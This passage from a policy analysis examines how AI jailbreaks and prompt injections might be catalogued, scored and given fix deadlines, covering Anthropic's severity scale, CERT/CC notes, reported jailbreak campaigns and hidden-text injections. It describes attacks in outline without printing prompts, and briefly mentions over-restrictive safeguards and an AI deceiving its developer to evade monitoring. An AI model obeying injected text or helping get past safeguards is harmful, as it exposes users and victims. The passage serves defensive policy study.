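The cells contain little information. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. For six of those seven, the status is "Unknown" for both techniques, with no statement from the company. Microsoft has no status, although its Copilot is among the affected products. CERT/CC reports that various vendors have altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but doesn't say which vendors or when.

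DeepSeek was the only developer with a statement in the note. The note marks it as "Not Affected" by one of the techniques, although CERT/CC's own description lists its product as affected. DeepSeek said it considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but it apparently did not dispute that the technique worked. A company could easily escape a deadline if it could close an entry by disagreeing about the definition, so the authority would have to decide the status by testing.

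Several other catalogues cover AI attacks or failures:

- MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of methods that attackers use against AI systems. It gives each method an identifier and suggests general countermeasures. Jailbreaking is a single entry, so the unit is a class of techniques.
- OWASP, a non-profit for software security, publishes a ranked list of ten risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection is number one, and the 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of it. The list contains advice on prevention and no records of individual flaws.
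- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, assigns identifiers to failures of AI systems, including biased or unreliable behaviour as well as security problems.
- The AI Incident Database numbers events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. One incident may involve several flaws, or none that anybody could name.
- Mozilla's 0DIN pays researchers who report jailbreaks and similar flaws, and gives each report its own identifier. Of these five it comes closest to listing individual jailbreaks.

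All five organisations use some kind of identifier or number. ATLAS, OWASP and the AI Incident Database are not designed to show whether a particular developer has fixed a particular model. None of the five has the authority to order a developer to fix anything, so a remediation deadline would have to come from elsewhere.

### AI products in the KEV catalogue

In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Langflow is a tool for assembling AI applications, and the flaw let people without an account run code on the server. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

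LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from one organisation to many developers' models, was listed in June 2026. The flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the machine hosting LiteLLM (The Hacker News, 2026). It affects versions from 1.74.2 and was fixed in 1.83.7. LiteLLM appeared again among seven listings on 2 September, alongside Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Starlette is a general toolkit for building web services in Python. Many AI services use it, but so do many services unrelated to AI.

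The Langflow and LiteLLM flaws are in how the server handles web requests, so an attacker can exploit them without manipulating a model. A programmer can correct them and release a new version. These listings therefore show that attackers are interested in AI companies' infrastructure, but set no precedent for listing a jailbreak.

No prompt injection flaw seems to have entered the KEV catalogue so far. One tally of CVE records filed under the Common Weakness Enumeration's prompt injection entry lists 17, none of them in the KEV catalogue. This evidence is incomplete, because another count has 29 records and some prompt injections may appear under other weakness types. One of the 17 also seems to be misfiled, since it is a flaw in an installer for building-control equipment that lets an attacker make the program load the wrong file, with no obvious connection to language models.

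A prompt injection flaw could still qualify for listing. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw has a CVE number and a patched version, and lacks only evidence of exploitation. CISA has rated it as not automatable and as giving partial control. If CISA listed it, federal agencies that use the program would have 14 days to update it under Directive 26-04. The existing system therefore already works for prompt injection flaws in the code around a model, but it fails at the first step for jailbreaks of hosted models, because they usually have no CVE number to list.

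### What an entry can safely say

A public entry for a jailbreak, like one for a software flaw, informs attackers as well as users. AI has made this problem worse for software. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. The research group Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, only the information available when each Firefox version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

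Preparing the experiment cost far more, with total spending on Firefox above $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after roughly the same spending. A published fix is therefore not always enough for an attacker, but Ament and colleagues reasonably conclude that vendors should assume it is. They advise vendors to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster.

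A developer of a hosted model can follow this advice more easily than a browser maker, because a new classifier takes effect at once and the developer never has to publish it. There doesn't have to be a gap for attackers to use, as long as the public entry appears only after the mitigation is in place.

In other respects, a jailbreak is harder to publish safely. GLM 5.3 had to work for many hours to turn a software fix into an attack, but someone who reads a clear description of a jailbreak technique may only have to write a prompt that follows it. If the mitigation is incomplete, a reworded version may still work on the same product. The technique may also work on other developers' models, and on copies of open-weight models that nobody will ever update. CERT/CC outlined both of its systemic jailbreaks and named the products they worked on when it did not know whether most of the developers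 had done anything.

A deadline doesn't require publishing the prompts. The developer and the authority could keep them, with a good range of rewordings, as a private test. The public entry could name the product, the dates on which the technique worked, the kind of harmful help it unblocked, and whether anyone is known to have used it. It could also give the date the developer learned of the problem and say whether the weakness is still open. If the weakness were serious and still open, even the product's name might have to wait, since attackers would then know where to look.

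An entry like this would not fit easily into the CVE system. A CVE record needs at least one public reference about the specific vulnerability, and should give enough detail to distinguish it from similar ones. If two secret techniques unblocked the same behaviour in the same product, the public could not tell their entries apart. A catalogue of jailbreaks would probably need its own identifiers, and an organisation that developers trust with the prompts and the public trusts to run the tests.

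## How severe a jailbreak must be to start the clock

A deadline for every jailbreak would be unworkable, because there are too many of them and most do little harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attack will get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for chemical weapons requests to Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for those to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and about a 50% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are rough, because real attempts resemble each other. But if every success started a clock, even a developer with good safeguards would always face a deadline.

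### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's three kinds of jailbreak differ in what they unblock, so telling them apart requires knowing what the safeguards are meant to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits the first outright, which includes writing ransomware. The second, "high-risk dual use", covers work that security professionals do every day but also helps attackers, such as developing exploits. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The fourth is benign work such as debugging. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of the third, which makes up much of the safety margin, and some of the fourth by mistake.

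A minor jailbreak of Fable 5 reaches only into that margin and might produce a list of fairly obvious flaws in a piece of code. A narrow harmful jailbreak might produce one kind of exploit, and a universal one would unblock much of the first two categories. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones.

A deadline for fixing minor jailbreaks could easily make safeguards worse. A developer with a wide safety margin refuses more harmless requests, so users have more refusals to get around and will find more minor jailbreaks than they would at a careless rival. The easiest way for the developer to comply would be to narrow the margin so that it no longer blocks those requests, but then more harmful requests would also get through.

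The developer could instead make its classifiers stricter, but that would make the model worse for ordinary users. Fable 5's safeguards were already annoying people in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a user whose conversation was switched to an older model after they asked how many r's are in "raspberry". The same thing happened to Kareem Carr, a Harvard biostatistician, when he mentioned his profession.

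Narrow harmful jailbreaks are harder to classify. Anthropic typically rates their severity as low to moderate because they limit what an attacker can do. That is probably right on average, but an attacker with a single goal needs only one jailbreak. An authority would therefore have to know how much harm a jailbreak makes possible as well as how many things it unblocks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

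In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that combines the two, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). Anthropic began working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5. The scale has four axes, and the table gives the points for each, as 新智元 reports them.

| Axis | Points | A jailbreak scores zero if | It scores full marks if |
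|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0–2 | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across several kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | Turning it into an attack takes a lot of skilled manual work | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

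The points add up to a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, and depends on whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed flaws and only an expert could pick out the two real ones, the gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, and measures how much work remains for someone who already knows the technique.

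If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known trick that worked on everything at the first attempt would get six points even if it gave attackers nothing new. The rule also makes mathematical sense, because on a scale where each level is several times worse than the last, adding points is roughly like multiplying risks, and multiplying by zero gain should give zero risk.

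But under this rule, if scorers give that same trick one point for gain instead of zero, its total rises from zero to seven out of ten. The most important decision on the scale is therefore whether a jailbreak gives attackers a small gain or none, and a developer and an outside researcher are also most likely to disagree about this.

The points also don't always match the three kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak that worked on a single vulnerability would get no points for breadth, but could still get eight in total if it gave expert-level help, needed one prompt and was public. A universal jailbreak that gave a small gain, took great skill to use and was secret would get three. If only universal jailbreaks started the clock, the rule would wrongly cover the lower-scoring jailbreak and not the higher-scoring one.

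The calculated level is a floor. Scorers can use their discretion to raise it but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- A particular output is serious enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.
- Nobody can mitigate the jailbreak in the near term.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved ones to create a materially greater risk.

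Anthropic says it will use the severity levels to decide how to respond, but it has not set a number of days for any of them. Its firmest commitment is to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banking systems, a case so urgent that a deadline would add little.

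### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use for logging. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, and the first patch came in December. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds this flaw, and scores the jailbreak in three situations.

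In the first scenario, it is December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, and an ordinary user gets the model to reveal it more or less by accident. This jailbreak is CJS-4. In the second, the date and flaw are the same, but the user is an expert tester who needs elaborate prompts, so the jailbreak is CJS-2. In the third, someone gets the model to reveal the flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

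新智元 attributes the difference between the first two to the expert's existing knowledge. The last two axes, ease and discoverability, seem a better explanation, since by assumption the expert had no other way of finding the flaw. Suppose the gain is worth four points in both cases. Before counting breadth, an accident that anybody could repeat would score eight, with full marks for ease and discoverability, while the expert's method might get no points for either and score four.

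The CJS-2 rating is still a little surprising, because the expert's jailbreak produces a new critical flaw in widely used software, which is Anthropic's own first example of a reason to raise a level. An authority that set deadlines by the calculated level alone would give the developer longer to deal with the expert's jailbreak, although the flaw would be just as damaging if it leaked. The deadline would depend heavily on whether the scorers used their discretion to raise the level.

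The model's output is the same in the second and third situations. Only conditions outside the model have changed, and Anthropic explains that the level differs "because the baseline moved". Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 out of 10. The two scores are compatible because CVSS measures the danger to somebody running an unpatched copy of Log4j, while CJS measures what a jailbroken model would add to an attacker's abilities.

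### The Frontier Model Forum's scheme and other scores

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These grades correspond to three of Anthropic's four axes.

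The Frontier Model Forum has a wider membership than the group of partners Anthropic named. Announcements listed in its *Publications* show Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as early members in 2023, with Amazon and Meta joining in 2024. A common scale would help an authority compare jailbreaks of rival products. However, grading a jailbreak does not set a deadline for fixing it, and an industry body has no power to impose a deadline on a developer that disagrees.

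Mozilla's bounty programme for jailbreaks takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for its JEF score, which also runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

The first two terms measure how many vendors and models the technique affects. RT measures how easily it transfers to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the output is. A technique with full marks for RT and FD would score a little over 6 if it worked on only one developer's model, and 10 if it worked on every developer's models.

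JEF and CJS define "breadth" differently. In CJS, it means the number of attacks a technique helps with. A technique gets no extra points for working on several developers' products, and it may lose points because capability gain falls when other models can give the same help. JEF is better suited to industry-wide warnings. CJS is closer to what an authority needs to set a deadline for one company, though it doesn't settle how to treat weaknesses that companies share.

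OWASP, the software security non-profit, is developing a third system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. It covers AI flaws in general, including poisoned training data, but focuses first on the risks of AI agents, which take actions for their users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a founding member of the AIVSS project, argues that the worst outcome would be for each developer and regulator to use its own scale. Software security had that problem before CVSS became the common standard.

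### Comparison with CVSS and Directive 26-04

| | CVSS base score | Directive 26-04 | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The flaw's own properties | Exposure, exploitation, automation and control | What a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, and how quickly it could become a real problem |
| Known exploitation | Not counted | Shortens the deadline | No axis for it |
| Where the product is in use | Not counted | Exposed and unexposed machines differ | Not counted |
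| Better tools elsewhere | No effect | Matter only if they make the attack automatable | Can reduce the level to zero |
| Result | A score from 0 to 10 | A number of days, or the next upgrade | A level from 0 to 4 |

Besides the base score, FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, has Threat metrics for things that change over time and Environmental metrics for a particular user's circumstances. If nobody fills these in, the calculation assumes the worst for both, so an unadjusted CVSS score tends to be too high and more information brings it down. The first CJS calculation is instead the minimum, and more information can raise it. The CVSS approach seems safer for a deadline, since a scorer who lacks information or time will err on the side of urgency.

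Many organisations used only the CVSS base score. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing what to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and expects any jailbreak scale to have a similar problem if people use it by itself.

The automation question has the clearest counterpart in CJS of the four questions in Directive 26-04, since ease of weaponization also measures how much human effort an attack takes. The exposure question matters less for a hosted model that anyone can sign up for, because such a model is always exposed, but it still matters when access is restricted. A jailbreak that worked on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be less urgent in Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, yet CJS would give it the same points in both models.

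Exploitation is the most important omission. Anthropic mentions active use in its example of the most severe class, and its list of reasons to raise a level is open-ended, so scorers could consider exploitation but don't have to. Discoverability is a poor substitute because a criminal gang may be using a technique it has kept secret. An authority that wanted to prioritize exploited jailbreaks would have to ask about exploitation separately, as CISA does, and use the severity level to set the deadline.

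### A baseline that moves

The idea of measuring a jailbreak against existing tools predates CJS. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that developers' safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model adds to the risk rather than offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. This reasoning is sound for a single product, because blocking help in one chatbot protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a search engine.

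In the case of the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 restrictions, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. 新智元 concludes that the jailbreak added no capability, rated CJS-0 and did not require anyone to suspend the model. That rating is the outlet's own, but it seems to follow from the rules, so using the scale could have changed the outcome substantially.

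The reasoning works less well when the other tools are AI models with weak safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives no more help than Grok will score zero. The weakest safeguards at any one developer would then reduce every other developer's obligations.

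This problem is worse when a technique works on every developer's products, as the two systemic jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note do. Each developer could say that its own jailbreak adds nothing because the others' models give the same help. Every jailbreak would then be rated CJS-0 and no developer would have a deadline, although a joint fix might well reduce the danger. An authority could avoid this circularity by comparing a jailbroken model only with what attackers can get without a jailbreak. That baseline would still include open-weight models, since their users can remove the safety training instead of using a jailbreak.

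A moving baseline also makes it unclear when a deadline ends. Suppose a developer has 14 days to deal with a CJS-3 jailbreak. On the tenth day, another company releases a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks. A new assessment would produce CJS-0, as with Log4Shell today. But Anthropic also says that a level cannot fall below its initial value, which suggests that the deadline stands. Keeping the date is probably best, because otherwise a developer that expected a rival's release could wait for it. For a jailbreak with a longer deadline, a fixed review date might be fairer.

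### Who does the scoring

Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen to reports but dispute the severity and choose their own timetable for updating safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has better contacts than most researchers. People without such contacts presumably find it even harder to get developers to act on their reports.

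A published scale would make these disputes easier to settle, because an outsider could point to the axis on which the developer's score looks wrong. But it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. 新智元 complains that Anthropic is writing the rules and stands to gain most from them. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to the scoring systems that some software vendors maintain for themselves, and would prefer a body such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance to take over. Having Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners doesn't solve the problem, because they also develop models.

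Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. It accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that developers and governments still need common terms for discussing how serious a jailbreak is. That is a fair reason to use the scale for communication, but it is not enough to justify using it to set deadlines, because a developer could then save itself work by scoring a jailbreak low.

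The rule that discretion can only raise a level offers some protection, but a developer who wants a lower level can still argue for a lower initial score. Under the zero rule, the developer would need to win only one argument, that the capability gain is nil. Capability gain is also the easiest axis for someone else to check. A government tester with the prompts could give the same tasks to a few widely available models and compare the results. The tester could check ease of weaponization in much the same way.

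Discoverability is harder to verify, and the person who reports the jailbreak partly controls it. A secret technique may score zero, but it scores two points once the reporter publishes it. Publication could therefore shorten the deadline for a developer that had ignored a report, much as Project Zero's publication dates put pressure on software vendors. A reporter could also abuse this by threatening to publish when the developer is already doing its best.

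### Jailbreaks with no quick remedy

Scorers can raise the level of a jailbreak if it exploits a basic capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. This makes sense as a judgement of severity, because attackers will have longer to use the jailbreak. But if higher levels brought shorter deadlines, raising the level would give developers less time to fix a jailbreak that is already slow to patch.

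CISA lists a software flaw, and so sets a deadline for it, only when a clear remedy exists. Applying the same rule to jailbreaks would be a mistake if it left the most dangerous ones without a deadline. It would also give developers a reason to say that they had no remedy. A more workable rule might set a short deadline for reducing the danger by any available means, such as restricting access to the affected feature, and a later one for a lasting solution. Severity would determine the first deadline, and technical difficulty would affect only the second.

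### Prompt injection and biology

CJS covers cybersecurity jailbreaks, and its axes are hard to apply to prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides text in an email that makes the recipient's assistant forward the recipient's private messages. The attacker has learned nothing about hacking and might have gotten the same messages through ordinary phishing. On a strict reading, the capability gain is zero and the attack is CJS-0, even if it works on millions of mailboxes.

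CVSS is a better fit for prompt injection, because there is a victim whose data has leaked. Severity also depends heavily on what the assistant can reach. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on a model that controls a company's live systems, and says jailbreak scores should reflect this. For prompt injection, questions like those in Directive 26-04, about exposure and how much control the attacker gains, would probably be more useful than Anthropic's four axes.

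Biology is closer to what CJS measures, because the worry is again that a model will give dangerous help to its user. But the scoring would need to change. Anthropic gives the most points to output that helps cybersecurity experts, whereas much of the danger with biological weapons may be that a model helps someone with little training do what previously took an expert. Breadth may also deserve less weight, because help with one dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe.

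The Log4Shell example doesn't apply well to biology, either. A jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell today is harmless partly because attackers already know about the flaw and partly because defenders have had five years to patch it. Dangerous biological knowledge can become public without anyone gaining a comparable defence. A low capability gain would still mean that the jailbreak added little, but it would be a weaker indicator of how much danger remained.

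Other tests cover biology but don't solve this problem. Gray Swan's figure for biological weapons requests to Gemini 4 Neon, 6.2%, measures how often an attack succeeds, not how much the answer would help someone make a weapon. An 0DIN test checks answers about anthrax for the technical content a real method would need, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for its bounty programme if it scores 70% or more. This comes closer to measuring harm, but an answer could pass by repeating what is already in a library. To set deadlines for biological jailbreaks, an authority would need specialists to judge what an answer adds to public information, without publishing the answer.

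## What "already being exploited" means for a jailbreak

A deadline for exploited jailbreaks needs a test for whether a jailbreak is being exploited, and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale does not include one. CISA's test for software assumes an attacker, a victim and malicious code, but the user of a jailbreak may not be an attacker, and the jailbreak itself is usually ordinary language.

### Four states of a jailbreak

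Many jailbreaks are known only to the researchers who found them and the developer they told. Amazon's researchers found the one that led to the suspension of Fable 5. CISA's definition of exploitation excludes security research, so it would not count this jailbreak as exploited. The US government still responded to it on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, by imposing export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Anthropic's account mentions no criminal use. A rule that required exploitation would have set a higher bar than the government did.

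A jailbreak may then appear on a forum or social media. This is roughly equivalent to publishing a proof of concept, which CISA says can make an attack more likely but does not show that one has happened or will happen. But the gap between publication and use is smaller for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can try a published prompt. People have almost certainly tried a jailbreak of a popular chatbot within hours of its posting, but nobody outside the company can tell who they were or what they wanted.

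Most people who use a jailbreak probably want nothing harmful. They may be curious, or want a rude joke or the ending of a detective novel, or have an ordinary programming question that a classifier keeps blocking. CISA's guidance does not clearly cover such people. It requires that the actor intend to succeed and act on a real system without its owner's permission, and a bored teenager jailbreaking a hosted chatbot arguably does both. The text of the 2021 directive is stricter and excludes the teenager, because it required reliable evidence that "a threat actor" was using the exploit against public or private organisations.

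The remaining state is use in an actual crime or attack, and only this one clearly meets the KEV standard. The standard still needs adapting, because CISA counts failed attempts, and a jailbreaker can fail in two ways. The model may refuse, or it may help and the crime may then go wrong. Refusals should not count as exploitation, because they show that the safeguards worked, and popular models presumably refuse so many requests every day that counting refusals would put every known technique on the list. If the model helped, the jailbreak should count as exploited even if the police caught the user before any damage.

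A workable standard for jailbreaks might therefore require reliable evidence that someone used the technique to get past a named product's safeguards, and that they used the result, or tried to, in a crime or an attack. Showing the first requires a record of the conversation, while showing the second often requires evidence from elsewhere.

The number of users is not a good substitute for either. A hundred thousand people may use one jailbreak for jokes while a single gang keeps another secret and uses it for extortion. Popularity also depends on how much the developer blocks, so a developer with a wide safety margin could have the most popular jailbreaks. Criminals can easily find a popular technique, but CJS already includes that in its discoverability score.

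Prompt injection fits CISA's existing standard better, because the attacker makes somebody else's system act without permission. The planted text would have to count as "malicious code", which stretches the term only a little, since the assistant carries out the text much as a computer runs a program.

### Who can see a jailbreak in use

Many people can observe an attack on ordinary software. The victim has a damaged or altered machine, a security firm may have sensors on the network, and researchers run honeypots. They can all report to CISA without asking the vendor, and CISA can compare their accounts.

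The victims of a jailbreak usually can't tell that one took place. A company that receives a convincing phishing email can't know whether a model wrote it, let alone which model or which prompt. With a hosted model, the evidence that connects the email to the jailbreak is in the developer's logs. A honeypot is little help, because an attacker who wants the real model has no reason to try a decoy.

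The developer's view is also incomplete. Its classifiers flag conversations they detect as harmful, but a successful jailbreak evades them, so the most effective techniques may leave the least evidence. The developer may find out later, from patterns across an account or from a tip. It can see what the user typed but not what they did afterwards, and an attacker can claim to be a security tester. The developer also does not keep some business customers' conversations, under the terms of their contracts.

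Logs don't last, either. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm group act legal, describes the European Commission's concern that the information leading up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten before a company knows about it. The Commission therefore expects companies to keep track of relevant information in advance. An authority that wanted proof of exploitation would have to require something similar, or a developer could truthfully say that it had no proof.

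Perhaps nobody can see a jailbreak being exploited on an open-weight model, because the user runs the model on a private computer and the developer receives no logs. Evidence might turn up on a computer that police have seized, or in malicious software that contains a prompt, but only by luck.

Criminal cases could become a better source of evidence for hosted models too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can demand a developer's logs and compare them with what happened to the victim. But a trial comes months or years after the attack, too late to start a deadline measured in days.

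Outsiders can investigate prompt injection more easily. The hidden text is often on a public page, where a security firm can find it, and if it came by email, the victim may have a copy. Outsiders can also set up a decoy assistant with no real data, have it browse the web, and record which pages contain instructions meant to take it over.

### The public record

The best-known early study of jailbreaks in circulation is "*Do Anything Now*" by Shen and colleagues (2024). They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, and traced them to 131 communities. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. In tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

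Those models are long out of date, so the success rates don't describe current ones. The study is still a good example of what outsiders can learn. It showed which prompts existed, how they spread and whether they worked in a laboratory. It could not show how many people used them, or for what, because conversations with the models are private. The time a prompt stayed online also doesn't show how long it worked, since a developer can block a technique without anyone taking the post down.

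Developers' threat reports provide evidence of actual attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had jailbroken Claude and used it against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

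Anthropic's report would probably meet the KEV standard, because CISA accepts a vendor's word that attackers are using a flaw in its own product. It would be harder to turn into a catalogue entry, because it was about a group and its campaign. The immediate response was to ban the group's accounts, which does not stop others from using the same technique. Outsiders also had to take most of the report on trust, because Anthropic had the logs.

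Failed attempts should not count as exploitation. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that state-backed hackers and propagandists had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. Under a literal reading of CISA's rules, those prompts were still being actively exploited. A more worrying Google report, from February 2026, described a tool that was sold to criminals as an independent AI model but ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. A developer that looks at one account at a time may see only a reseller and miss the criminals using its service.

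OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024 and October 2025. By its account, they were mostly adding AI to methods they already had, not gaining new abilities to attack. Much of this work, such as translating messages or correcting code, needs no jailbreak because the individual requests look harmless. Evidence that criminals use a model therefore does not show that they have jailbroken it, and changing the safeguards against jailbreaks might not have stopped these networks.

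A developer's logs don't show what attackers do with other tools. In an example from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. If a developer blocks a jailbreak and sees no further use of it in the logs, the attackers may have given up or moved to a competitor.

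All these reports are selective. Developers choose what to publish, and those that look hardest will find the most. If a deadline depended on developers' own evidence, a company with a large investigations team would face one much more often than a company that never looked. The same bias would affect any comparison of products by the number of exploited jailbreaks.

Outsiders have found prompt injection attempts on live websites. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers on a public server, telling AI reviewers to praise them. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. In 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems, including one apparently meant to get a scam advertisement past an automated reviewer. These searches can find the planted text and sometimes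 show its purpose, but they usually can't show whether a model obeyed it. Only the assistant's operator could check that. Under CISA's rules an attempt would be enough to count as exploitation, which seems right here because planting the text is already an attack on somebody else's system.

### Reporting channels and their time limits

An authority that can't see the logs has to get evidence from someone who can. The table shows the status, in December 2026, of several channels that might carry that evidence.

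| Channel | Who takes part | Time limit for reporting | Would a jailbreak in use trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Companies that volunteer | None | No, it handles software vulnerabilities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if it leads to harm from a catastrophic risk |
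| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | As in California |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if serious harm or a serious security breach follows |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies | None | Members may share it but need not report it |

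All the time limits are for telling someone. None of them requires a developer to fix the jailbreak by a certain date.

#### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June executive order told the Treasury, working with CISA and other agencies, to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings, and helps prioritise and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not mention jailbreaks or set any reporting deadline.

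The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, had begun taking in vulnerabilities. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle mainly deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than flaws in AI models. It is also not a channel for evidence of attacks. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), organisations should report active incidents through the existing incident channels. Gold Eagle could still pass on a report about a jailbreak if its managers wanted it to. It discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC, which also works there, has already published notes on jailbreaks.

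Companies may hesitate to volunteer evidence that could be used against them. A 2015 federal law gives them some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Wiley Rein noted in September that the law was due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological advice would count as a cyber threat.

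#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gets into, alters or steals the model's weights, and this results in death or injury
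- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

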